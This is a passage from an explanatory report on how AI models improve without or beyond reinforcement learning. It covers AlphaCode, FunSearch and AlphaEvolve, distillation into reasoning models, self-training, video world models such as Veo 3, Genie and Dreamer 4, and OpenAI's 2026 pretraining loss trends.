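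AlphaCode doesn't quite meet the strict definition, because its fine-tuning borrowed from RL. Ordinary SFT trains a model to give some probability to every human solution, but a contestant needs only one that works. DeepMind therefore used a variation of GOLD, an offline RL algorithm that multiplies each token's training update by P, the probability the model already gives that token. This changes the update from ∇ ln P to P ∇ ln P, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. DeepMind's version multiplied by the square root of P, or by 0.05 if that was larger. The multiplier was 0.9 for a token at 81% and 0.1 for one at 1%, so the model concentrated on solutions close to what it would already have written.

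DeepMind also labelled each training solution as correct or incorrect and always asked the finished model for a correct one. This closely resembles asking Decision Transformer for a high score.

These additions helped, but much less than pretraining. In tests on a smaller model with 100,000 programs per problem, the correctness labels and a related training task raised the share of problems solved from 19.3% to 20.2%, and GOLD raised it to 21.5%. Without pretraining, the model solved only 10.5%. With 1,000 programs per problem, the labels and GOLD mattered more, together raising the score from 6.8% to 12.4%. AlphaCode also never learned from running its own programs, the main thing later RL on code added.

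### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a frozen code-writing model called Codey with a program that scores its work. FunSearch shows the best programs to Codey so that it can improve on them, whereas AlphaCode used its checker only to choose among finished programs.

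Their best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break the rule, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3). The problem is to find the largest possible cap set. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and far too many combinations to try.

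FunSearch doesn't ask the model for the points themselves. The researchers wrote a simple program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. The model writes only the function that sets the priorities. One round goes like this:

1. FunSearch picks two earlier priority functions from its database, favouring short ones with high scores.
2. It puts them in a prompt from worse to better, followed by the first line of a new version.
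3. Codey writes the rest of the new version.
4. The scoring program builds a cap set with the new function and counts its points. It discards functions that crash, take too long or give an invalid set.
5. The new function goes into the database with its score, and the next round begins.

The database keeps several separate populations of functions, so one early success doesn't take over the whole search. FunSearch periodically deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each from a good function in one of the surviving populations.

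The first function gave every point the same priority. After about a million samples, FunSearch had found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). The researchers could read the winning function and used it to work out an explicit description of the set by hand.

FunSearch resembles AlphaZero without the training step. It saves its discoveries in a database, but its language model, Codey, is no better at mathematics after the search than before. Any RL in Codey's earlier training probably doesn't explain the discoveries, because Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered little as long as it had trained on enough code.

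AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, extends the method to whole programs of up to hundreds of lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system needs thousands of samples, where FunSearch used millions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method before that, from 1969, needed 49. Programs can multiply larger matrices by splitting them into blocks repeatedly and using the method at each level, so the saving compounds. For matrices with about a million rows, it saves 19% of the multiplications.

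On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google chose this rule over a deep RL approach because the rule worked better and engineers could read it.

Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did clearly worse when they kept giving the model the original program instead of its best later ones, or when they used only a small language model. AlphaEvolve normally uses Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, which Google had trained partly with RL, so it avoids RL only in the sense that the models aren't updated during the search. The method doesn't depend on Google's models, though. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's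 published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

Like RL with verifiable rewards, this kind of search is limited mainly by its need for a program that can score any attempt, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments. It also has to start again for every new problem.

### Copying a reasoning model

In early 2025, two teams used about a thousand examples to turn a chat model into a reasoning model. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions for *s1* and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that ordinary models could solve, then chose 1,000 covering 50 subjects. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba, on these examples took 26 minutes with 16 GPUs.

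Fine-tuning raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. The team then added "budget forcing", which raised it to 56.7%. Whenever the model generated the marker that ends its reasoning, their program replaced it with the word "Wait". AIME has only 30 problems, so the gains were seven problems from fine-tuning and two from budget forcing.

The automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 example solutions correct. The model therefore seems to have learned mostly how to try an approach to a problem, check it and go back. Choosing the examples well also mattered. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave much worse results.

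Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained the same Qwen model on 817 examples and report that its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Their starting score differs from the s1 team's partly because they averaged over 16 randomly sampled attempts, whereas the s1 team used one attempt in which the model chose the most likely token at each step.

Ye and colleagues argue that the model already had the ability from pretraining and the examples only brought it out. To test this, they trained the older Qwen1.5 on the same 817 examples. It had the same design and size as the newer model but was pretrained on less mathematics and code. It reached only 10.0%, which is good evidence that a thousand examples can't replace pretraining.

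But the examples came largely from models trained with RL. R1 and a model distilled from it wrote some of LIMO's solutions, alongside people and Qwen models. The reasoning in s1's examples first came from Gemini, and Google has said that it trains its thinking models with RL. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the s1 team later replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's. Both teams also started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on which Alibaba had already used RL. So s1 and LIMO show that a model can learn to reason without *further* RL if it learns from a teacher trained extensively with RL.

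Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on larger training sets. Training on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions lowered its AIME score to 6.5%, while training on 114,000 solutions written by R1 raised it to 50.2%. This suggests that the source of the solutions matters a lot, but the two sets also contained different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

DeepSeek made the most direct comparison between copying and RL. In its original R1 paper, it applied more than 10,000 steps of RL to the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. It separately fine-tuned the same base model on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1:

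| Test | Direct RL | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |

Distillation is clearly the better choice for anyone who wants a good small model and can get R1's outputs. But the result doesn't show that RL is unnecessary, because most of the training examples came from R1's own RL. R1's base model was about 20 times larger than the small model, so RL could find solutions that the small model would rarely have produced. Without a better model to copy, the small model's developers would have had to find those solutions some other way.

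When data is scarce, RL may work better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for small models. *LIMR* (2025) reports that RL on 1,389 well-chosen problems matched RL on the full set of 8,523 and compared well with SFT for smaller models. This is compatible with DeepSeek's result, because DeepSeek used several hundred times as many distillation examples as the s1 and LIMO teams.

### Letting a teacher grade every token

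Ordinary distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. When the student later writes its own answers, it makes mistakes the teacher wouldn't have made and then has to continue from positions it never saw in training. On-policy distillation fixes this by having the student write the answers. The teacher reads them and gives its own probability for each token. Training reduces

L = E[Σ ln(π(yₜ) / π_T(yₜ))]

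where π(yₜ) is the probability that the student gave to token yₜ of its answer, π_T(yₜ) is the teacher's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the answer. If the student gave a token 60% and the teacher gives it 5%, the token adds 2.5 to the loss, and training discourages it. If the student gave it 30% and the teacher gives it 60%, the token subtracts 0.7, and training encourages it.

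In the earlier example about the divisors of 360, GRPO's only feedback was that an attempt had ended in the wrong answer. A good teacher model would probably assign a low probability to the step where the student multiplies the exponents without adding one, which is much more useful feedback than one pass or fail for thousands of tokens.

On-policy distillation can save a lot of compute. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites Alibaba's Qwen3 report, in which on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for RL. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 of a teacher's answers, then brought it to 70% with about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The company estimated a 9- to 30-fold compute saving over further ordinary distillation, not over RL.

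*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) calculates that on-policy distillation needs about as much computation per update as GRPO, or slightly more if the teacher is larger than the student. Distillation saves computation because it needs fewer updates, and sometimes because the student learns the teacher's shorter answers. RL uses most of its computation to search for approaches that work, and a student with a teacher can skip that search.

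Distillation still requires a teacher that has learned through its own search, and in that paper the teacher was trained with GRPO. Suppose RL takes 18,000 GPU-hours for the teacher and would take as many for each student, while distillation takes 1,800 per student. For one student, training a teacher first uses 19,800 GPU-hours, which is more than using RL directly. For ten students, it uses 36,000 instead of 180,000. On-policy distillation can therefore save a lot of compute for a company that sells models in several sizes, because it spreads the results of one RL run across them.

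### Training on one's own correct answers

On-policy distillation is close to RL, because the student learns from its own attempts and the teacher supplies a kind of reward. Training a model to imitate only its own correct answers, without a teacher, is even closer.

STaR, a method from 2022, trains a model in rounds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how, in each round, the model writes out its reasoning for many problems and then trains on the attempts that reach the right answer. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simpler, related method from 2023. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it samples many solutions to each problem and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. Both methods look like supervised learning, since the model learns only to predict the text of good solutions.

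For a problem on which correct attempts earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the expected reward is p, the model's chance of success. This is the sum of π(y) over all correct answers y. The policy gradient, which is the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, is then

∇p = Σ π(y) ∇ ln π(y), summed over correct answers

= p × (the average of ∇ ln π(y) over the model's correct answers)

The first line uses the rule ∇π = π ∇ ln π, which GOLD also uses. The average in the second line is the direction in which SFT on the model's correct answers would move the weights. SFT and RL therefore move the weights in the same direction, and the sizes of their updates differ only by the factor p. If the model succeeds 25% of the time, the SFT update is four times as large, which a developer can cancel out by taking smaller steps.

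With many problems, training on the model's correct answers still matches plain RL if the developer keeps all of them. Suppose the model attempts each of two problems 16 times and solves the easy one 12 times and the hard one once. Keeping all 13 correct answers gives the easy problem 12 times the weight, as plain RL would. Keeping one correct answer per problem gives them equal weight, which shifts training toward hard problems.

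GRPO also makes failed attempts less likely, which filtered SFT never does directly. Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't change the average direction of the update, but it reduces the noise from having only a few attempts. A bigger difference is that the derivation assumes fresh attempts from the current model, while STaR and rejection sampling take many training steps on one batch, so the model is soon training on the outputs of an older version of itself. This may partly explain why, in experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues, a network trained to reproduce its own successes levelled off while RL kept improving.

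By the usual definition, STaR is a simple form of RL, whatever its developers call it. A company could truthfully report that it used only supervised fine-tuning even if it used a checker to reward its model's own successful outputs.

The derivation doesn't cover s1 or LIMO, whose examples came mostly from other models, or Codex-S, which learned from functions people had written.

### Attempts to avoid RL in 2026

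Some newer methods remove the checker as well. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on programs the models had written, without checking whether any worked. This substantially raised the scores of six models from three families on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark.

If a model trains on a fair sample of its own answers, the updates cancel out on average, because the total probability of all answers is always 1 and so its gradient, the sum of π ∇ ln π over all answers, is zero. The researchers, who work at Apple, skewed the sample by changing how random the model's choices were and cutting off its least likely tokens. The model could then learn to avoid unlikely tokens that might ruin a program. Like power sampling, the method makes different use of probabilities the model already has, but it changes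 the model permanently.

The starting models were instruction-following and thinking models, which developers usually train with RL. The result therefore shows that *more* RL isn't the only way to improve such a model, but it provides little evidence about models that never had any.

Whether a checker is necessary seems to depend on the task. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) also tested models learning from their own code, and only the version with the strictest filter improved. That filter required the program to launch, and requiring only that it could be built wasn't enough.

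Another approach is self-distillation, in which one copy of the model, the teacher, sees the correct solution and grades every token written by a second copy that doesn't see it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says this matches RL on reasoning with 10 to 100 times less computation. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) carefully reproduced two of these methods and found weaker gains than had first appeared. In mathematics, seeing the solution hardly changed the teacher's probabilities. Much more of one method's reported gain came from copying the model's thinking mode into its ordinary answers, and developers generally build thinking modes with RL. The survey's figure is therefore probably too optimistic for mathematics.

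No leading AI model is known to have been trained without RL as of December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have all described using it, and even GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released without reasoning training, was trained with RLHF. Open projects that aim for top results in programming contests also use RL. The system in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines synthetic data, SFT, RL and repeated refinement of its programs during the contest. The paper also lists GenCluster, which won gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics by generating many programs and selecting among them, much as AlphaCode did. But GenCluster used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had already been trained with RL.

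A leading model may be possible without RL. Nobody has published a serious attempt to get as far as possible with prediction alone at the scale of today's largest models, because a company that can use both methods has little reason to give one up.

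## Video models and learned simulators

Large video generators come closer than the leading language models to learning by prediction alone. They learn mainly by reconstructing clips from the web, without a program that rewards right answers. LeCun was thinking mostly of video when he argued in 2016 that prediction would make up most of machine learning. By 2025 video models were good enough to test that idea, and developers had turned some into simulators in which a person or an AI agent can act.

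### Learning to remove noise

A language model writes one token at a time. OpenAI's video generator Sora instead used diffusion, which starts from random noise and turns it into a clip step by step. Bill Peebles of the Sora team explains the difference in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*.

To train one, a program mixes real footage with noise, and the network learns to undo the damage. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, give a common version:

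x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

L = ‖f(x_τ, τ) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Here x₁ is the real footage, x₀ is pure noise, and τ is the share of real footage in the mixture, from 0 to 1. The network's output f should match x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the footage. Suppose a pixel's true brightness is 0.8, its noise value is −0.4, and τ is 0.25. The network receives −0.1 and should output 1.2. Adding the remaining three quarters of that change, 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, takes the pixel from −0.1 to 0.8. Real systems usually work on a compressed version of the footage, and they also give the network a text description so that a prompt can later control the result.

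The model has to generate each picture in small steps because squared error is lowest for an average of the possible outcomes. If a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right, the best single prediction is a blur of both. After a few small steps, the partly formed picture shows the ball going more one way than the other, and the network can predict that outcome. Typical diffusion models take 64 or more steps, which makes them slow. When Hafner and colleagues simply cut 64 steps to 4, their model ran about eleven times faster, but its pictures became much worse. They recovered most of the quality by training the network so that each large step matched two smaller ones.

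Learning to remove noise could teach a model some physics, because a noisy picture of a falling cup is easier to clean up if the model knows how far the cup should have fallen. The same training might also teach planning, since a clip of someone solving a puzzle shows the steps in order, and a model can't continue it well without producing sensible steps.

A video model's training loss counts every pixel. A 720p frame has about 920,000 pixels, and a ball 20 pixels wide covers about 310 of them, or 0.03%. A model could put the ball in the wrong place with very little increase in its loss. Language models have a similar problem, because their loss gives a comma as much weight as a word in a key step of a proof, but it is probably worse in video, where much of the picture is texture.

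### What Veo 3 can do from a prompt

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested whether Veo 3 could do visual tasks it hadn't been trained for. They work at Google DeepMind, which makes Veo. They gave the model a written instruction and a picture to use as the first frame, but no worked examples, and it generated an eight-second clip.

The study covers 18,384 clips. For a survey of 62 tasks, the researchers made 12 clips per task and judged the results themselves. Veo 3 succeeded in all 12 clips when sharpening a blurred picture and when showing two robot hands opening a jar. It popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only one of 12.

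Wiedemer and colleagues ran larger tests on seven further tasks. In one, the model had to generate a clip of a red circle sliding through a maze to a green circle, and a program rejected any clip in which the red circle crossed a wall. On mazes of 5 × 5 squares, Veo 3 solved 78% at least once in ten attempts, while its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14%. If all the mazes were equally hard, these figures would imply single-attempt success rates of about 14% and 1.5%. Google had announced the two models only five months apart, so video models were improving quickly. The researchers don't explain what changed in the training, so the reason for the gain is unclear.

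Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that can also read images, was tested on the mazes for comparison. It beat Veo 3 on small mazes presented as text characters, but fell behind on 9 × 9 mazes and generally struggled with mazes presented as pictures.

The symmetry test used a grid of 10 × 16 cells with a pattern on the left half. Veo 3 had to colour all 80 cells on the right correctly to complete the mirror image. Its score depended heavily on the wording:

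| Instruction | Familiar shapes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect the pattern instantly and leave the existing half alone | 48% | 68% |
| Reflect the pattern | 28% | 40% |
| "You're a master symmetry solver", then fill in the right side | 24% | 8% |
| Show a timelapse of a pixel artist drawing the pattern | 8% | 20% |

These scores are for single attempts on 25 grids of each kind, and a clip counts as correct if any of its frames was right. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that a score is a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better prompt might raise it. That is reasonable, but it also means someone with a new task can't rely on the best score.

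Other results are weaker than they look. When Veo 3 was asked to line up all the animals in a photograph, at least one of its ten attempts had the right number in up to 93% of cases. But the photographs showed one to nine animals, so random guessing would get the number right at least once in ten attempts 69% of the time. On visual analogies, Veo 3 could copy a change of colour or size, but it did worse than chance on reflections and rotations. Taking the most common of its ten answers lowered those scores further, so it was repeating the same mistakes.

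Video prediction may not explain all of the successes either. Google's service passes each prompt through a language model that rewrites it, and the researchers think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found, however, that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes or the symmetry task from the picture. The tasks also may not have been entirely new to Veo 3. Nobody trained it specifically to solve mazes, but a large collection of web video may well include people solving them.

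### Tests of physics and of unfamiliar worlds

Veo 3's physics was unreliable even in simple scenes. In sets of 12 clips, a rock dropped into water behaved correctly ten times and a bottle cap seven times. Falling objects behaved correctly in half the clips. When the prompt asked for a person to get a walnut out of an aquarium, 11 clips showed the person using a tool, but in ten of those the tool passed through the glass.

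Wiedemer and colleagues list stranger failures. A dropped glass landed without breaking and then stood upright. Two colliding objects paused on impact, and then an invisible force seemed to push them together. A golf ball went into a vase through a neck too narrow for it. These scenes look realistic frame by frame, which is most of what the pixel loss measures.

It is hard to tell whether a model trained on web video has learned a rule or remembers similar footage. Hafner and colleagues could better control for this in Minecraft, a game in which players dig, build and make tools in a world of blocks. Their system, Dreamer 4, includes a world model, which predicts how an environment (here, the game) will change after each mouse movement or key press. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play.

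A person then tried 16 tasks, including digging a pit, riding a boat and building a wall, inside Dreamer 4's world model and earlier ones, with each model generating the picture in response to the controls. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model, five in the larger version of a model called Oasis, and none in another called Lucid. After the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, it generated large structures that the player had not built. Such structures may be likely to come next in a typical recording, but these particular actions would not have produced them.

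Hafner and colleagues also tested unfamiliar scenery. Most of Minecraft takes place in the Overworld, which has forests and oceans, while the Nether is full of lava and the End has black towers. A model trained only on Overworld video made poor predictions in the Nether. A second model trained on video of all three places, but with players' actions recorded only for the Overworld. In the Nether and the End, it got 76% to 80% of the benefit of having recorded actions from all three, depending on the measure of picture accuracy. Most of what it learned about the controls in the Overworld therefore carried over to places it had only watched.

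The results cover only one game and one model, so a much larger model trained on more varied video might do better. For now, they suggest that video prediction generalizes best to situations similar to those in its training footage, as text prediction generally does with its training text.

### Simulators for agents

Most real tasks have no exact simulator like the one AlphaZero used. A world model offers a way to learn one from recordings.

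*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a general learned simulator from Google DeepMind. A user types a description, and the model generates a world the user can move through, at 720p and 24 frames a second. It creates each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the user's latest action. This is harder than generating a whole clip at once because errors can build up. Genie 3's worlds stayed largely consistent for a few minutes, and its visual memory went back about one minute.

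DeepMind also let an agent called SIMA pursue goals in these worlds. SIMA, which was trained separately, chose the actions, and Genie 3 predicted their results without any information about the goal. Parker-Holder and Fruchter presented this as a test of whether Genie 3's worlds would be suitable for training agents in future. They did not report that SIMA became more capable by practising there. Agents could perform only a limited range of actions, and interactions between several agents remained difficult to simulate.

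Meta's V-JEPA 2 uses prediction to control real robots. Following an approach LeCun has championed, it predicts a compact summary of the missing part of a video instead of every pixel, which lets it ignore details like the exact movement of leaves. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the model trained first on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video to learn how a robot arm's actions change the scene.

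To move an object, the robot starts with a picture of the desired result. The system considers possible sequences of actions, predicts the summary of the scene that each would produce, and picks one whose predicted summary is close to that of the goal picture. It can then act, look again and replan. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way. *World Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that they did so without task-specific training or reward. The system relied on prediction to know what actions do and on planning to choose among them, so it needed inference compute but no RL. Picking and placing is a short task, though, and a single picture can show its goal. In a longer task, small prediction errors would add up, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with its length.

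Dreamer 4 does use RL, but only inside its world model. Its goal was to find a diamond in Minecraft without practising in the game, as a robot's developers might want to avoid letting a half-trained robot practise on real objects. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict the recorded video from the players' actions.
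2. The system learned to imitate the players' actions on 20 tasks, such as making particular tools, and to predict when a task would earn a reward.
3. The agent practised in the world model. Starting from a recorded moment, it chose actions, the world model generated the results, and the learned reward model scored them.

In the third phase, the system also learned to estimate how much reward would follow from each situation. Training made the agent's actions more likely when the results were better than that estimate and less likely when they were worse. Unlike in GRPO, the size of the difference didn't matter. As in RLHF, a penalty kept the agent close to its starting behavior, which it had learned by imitation. The world model is probably least reliable in situations unlike the recordings.

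Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test games and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine them, in 29%. An agent that imitated the same recordings but started from Gemma 3, Google's pretrained model for text and images, made the pickaxe in 11%. VPT, an older OpenAI agent that had imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube play, rarely got past making sticks.

Hafner and colleagues also tested each part of the method. Imitation worked better when it started from the world model than when it started from Gemma 3, even though Gemma had trained on far more data. Video prediction had evidently produced knowledge useful for making decisions, although the world model had the advantage of training on Minecraft itself. Most of Dreamer 4's knowledge of the game came from prediction. RL then used that knowledge to improve on imitation, raising success rates, with larger gains on harder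 steps, and making the agent faster.

The researchers also helped the agent by giving it a fixed list of intermediate tasks to complete in order. They did this because each reward counted for 0.3% less per frame of delay. A reward 50 seconds away had only about 5% of its full value, and a diamond 20 minutes away would have had almost none.

The previous version, Dreamer 3, trained in the real game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every Dreamer 3 agent discovered diamonds within 100 million steps, without human recordings. This result counts a discovery at any point in training, so it isn't comparable with Dreamer 4's 0.7%, but it suggests that practice in the real environment is still very valuable where it is cheap and safe. Dreamer 3 also learned its representation of the game mostly through prediction. Its developers blocked different training signals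 from shaping that representation and found that the prediction signal mattered more than the reward signal.

### Reinforcement learning for the generators

RL can also train the video generator itself. Researchers have adapted GRPO to groups of clips made from the same prompt, with rewards for qualities such as sharp visuals, natural motion and fidelity to the prompt. This is closer to RLHF than to the training that produced o1, because it mostly improves what viewers notice. A reward model based on appearance could easily give a high score to a clip in which a walnut passes through glass.

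Something more like RLVR would be possible for tasks with checkable answers. The program that Wiedemer and colleagues used to grade mazes could also provide the reward, and they expect training with such automatic checks to improve Veo's scores. On the tasks they tested, they liken Veo 3 to a pretrained language model before instruction tuning or RLHF.

The gain from Veo 2 to Veo 3 would matter a lot for this kind of training. At a success rate of 1.5%, about 21% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success to learn from, compared with about 91% at a success rate of 14%. However, each attempt would require generating a whole video, and a program that checks whether a glass breaks realistically is much harder to write than one that checks whether a circle has crossed a wall.

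### Genie 4 and the end of Sora

Google previewed Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Genie 4 adds sound, simulates people much better than Genie 3 and lets users steer characters in real time. It relies on several of Google's other models, including Gemini, which analyses the scene, breaks a goal into steps and checks the new frames to see whether each step has worked.

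DeepMind is also studying how to use Genie 4 with Gemini 4 Argon, its main reasoning model, to train robots. An engineer might ask for footage of a robot arm soldering two car parts together. Argon would turn the request into dozens of detailed prompts, one for each part of the job, and Genie 4 would generate the video. Developers could then train a real robot on the video. This could ease the shortage of robot data, but the robot may learn impossible movements if the video breaks the laws of physics. Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*).

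OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 24 March 2026 that it would shut down Sora, six months after launching it as an app. It had said Sora 2 might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video". According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, each clip took minutes to generate and needed far more processing power than text or images.

OpenAI attributed Sora's closure to growing demand for compute and the need to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, in a statement to CNN for *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026). It didn't say that the compute would go to training language models, which is a popular explanation for the closure. Tangermann's *Slopped Out* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted the capacity for coding and business products based on its next model, code-named Spud. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) cites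 a report that OpenAI had already completed Spud's initial development, so much of the compute may have gone to running the model for customers. Sora's downloads had also fallen 45% by January.

OpenAI kept the Sora research team, which now works on simulating the world for robotics. But in Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that Sora was on "a different branch of the tech tree" from the company's GPT reasoning models, and that pursuing both was very hard.

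### A separate line so far

Progress in video has so far had little visible effect on the general ability of leading AI systems. If Sora had been making OpenAI's language models noticeably better at reasoning or coding, the company would have had a strong reason to keep it running at full scale. Its decision not to is evidence about its priorities when compute is scarce, but a company with more compute might have kept both video and language models. Google has kept both, but in Genie 4 the language model reportedly helps the video model more than the video model helps it. Gemini does the planning and checking, much as a language model probably solved Veo 3's Sudoku puzzles.

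The separation isn't complete. Gemini can interpret frames, so its training must have included images or video, and Google may be using lessons from Veo and Genie to improve it. None of the comparisons here is a fair test, which would train two otherwise identical general models, one on much more video, and compare them on tasks that don't involve pictures. Dreamer 4 shows that predicting video can help an agent act in the environment shown in the video, and V-JEPA 2 shows that some of this works on real robots. The case for video is therefore strongest in robotics, where text contains little of the necessary information and practice is slow.

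## 2026: pretraining speeds up again

For almost three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's language models kept getting better even though their pretraining hardly improved. Then, in early 2026, pretraining began to improve quickly. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5, and outsiders learned how sharp the change was. He acknowledged that competitors would learn where OpenAI stood, but he wanted companies to use such figures to set shared safety limits.

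### Thirteen models on one test

OpenAI tested 13 base models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news gives the post's figures for GPT-3.5, for GPT-4 and for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The other two figures in this table come from oaoage's account of Kaplan's reply:

| Model | Loss | Geometric mean probability of the right token |
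|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began producing major mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

Small differences in loss per token add up over a longer text. For a function of 100 tokens, lowering the average loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the model about 3.3 million (e^15) times as likely to write exactly that function.

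Pachocki holds that other methods mostly make use of what pretraining provides. If he is right, important new abilities should appear as the loss reaches new lows. His main example is the mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the model would give the typical correct token a probability of about 50%.

The mathematical breakthrough fits this view but is weak evidence for it. The systems behind it almost certainly also relied on reinforcement learning (RL) and a lot of inference compute, so we can tell from the loss which model made the breakthrough, but not how much pretraining contributed. Particular losses are also easier to link to particular abilities in hindsight. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

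### A break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, fitted the losses with two straight lines, and the fit placed the bend between them in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also put on its chart.

Scaling laws would lead us to expect a slight slowdown instead. In the 2020 law of Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute. If C grows by a factor G each year, the loss L falls at a yearly rate of

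0.05 × L × ln G

so with steady growth in compute, the rate shrinks a little as L gets lower. We can also use the formula to work out how much growth each of METR's slopes would need. A fall of 0.022 a year at a loss of 0.91 needs compute to grow 1.6-fold a year. A fall of 0.156 a year at a loss of 0.80 needs it to grow about 50-fold. Better data and algorithms can supply part of that growth, because they let a company reach the same loss with less compute.

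This conversion is rough, since the exponent comes from much older models trained on web text. Still, both results are odd, because 1.6-fold growth a year is very little for a leading AI company, and no company could keep up 50-fold growth for long.

The slow period also had two phases. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other, and then hardly moved. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was little better than GPT-4 on this measure. The trend line's fall of 0.022 a year averages these two phases. The whole drop from 0.99 to 0.76, between late 2022 and autumn 2026, averages about 0.06 a year. The pace since February is less than three times that, which is still a large acceleration but much smaller than sevenfold.

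The data are also limited. Fitting a bent line means estimating four numbers (its starting height, two slopes and the date of the bend) from at most 13 models. Some of those models, such as GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, possibly because they share a base model.

### Recovering from a stall

OpenAI had a good reason to neglect pretraining for a while. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training still used little compute and expanding it improved models greatly. A company with limited compute would expand post-training first. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

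gw (2026) gives a less flattering explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. In gw's account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated improvements together. OpenAI president Greg Brockman had described Spud, the model the company was preparing when it closed Sora, as the result of two years of research. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart.

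gw also thinks the timing of the later models fits. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, was probably GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. That would put its pretraining five or six months after Spud's. Outside estimates of the largest training runs are usually three to four months, so OpenAI had time for another one. It could have used its repaired methods and unused computing capacity for a series of larger runs, without any help from AI researchers that were themselves getting faster.

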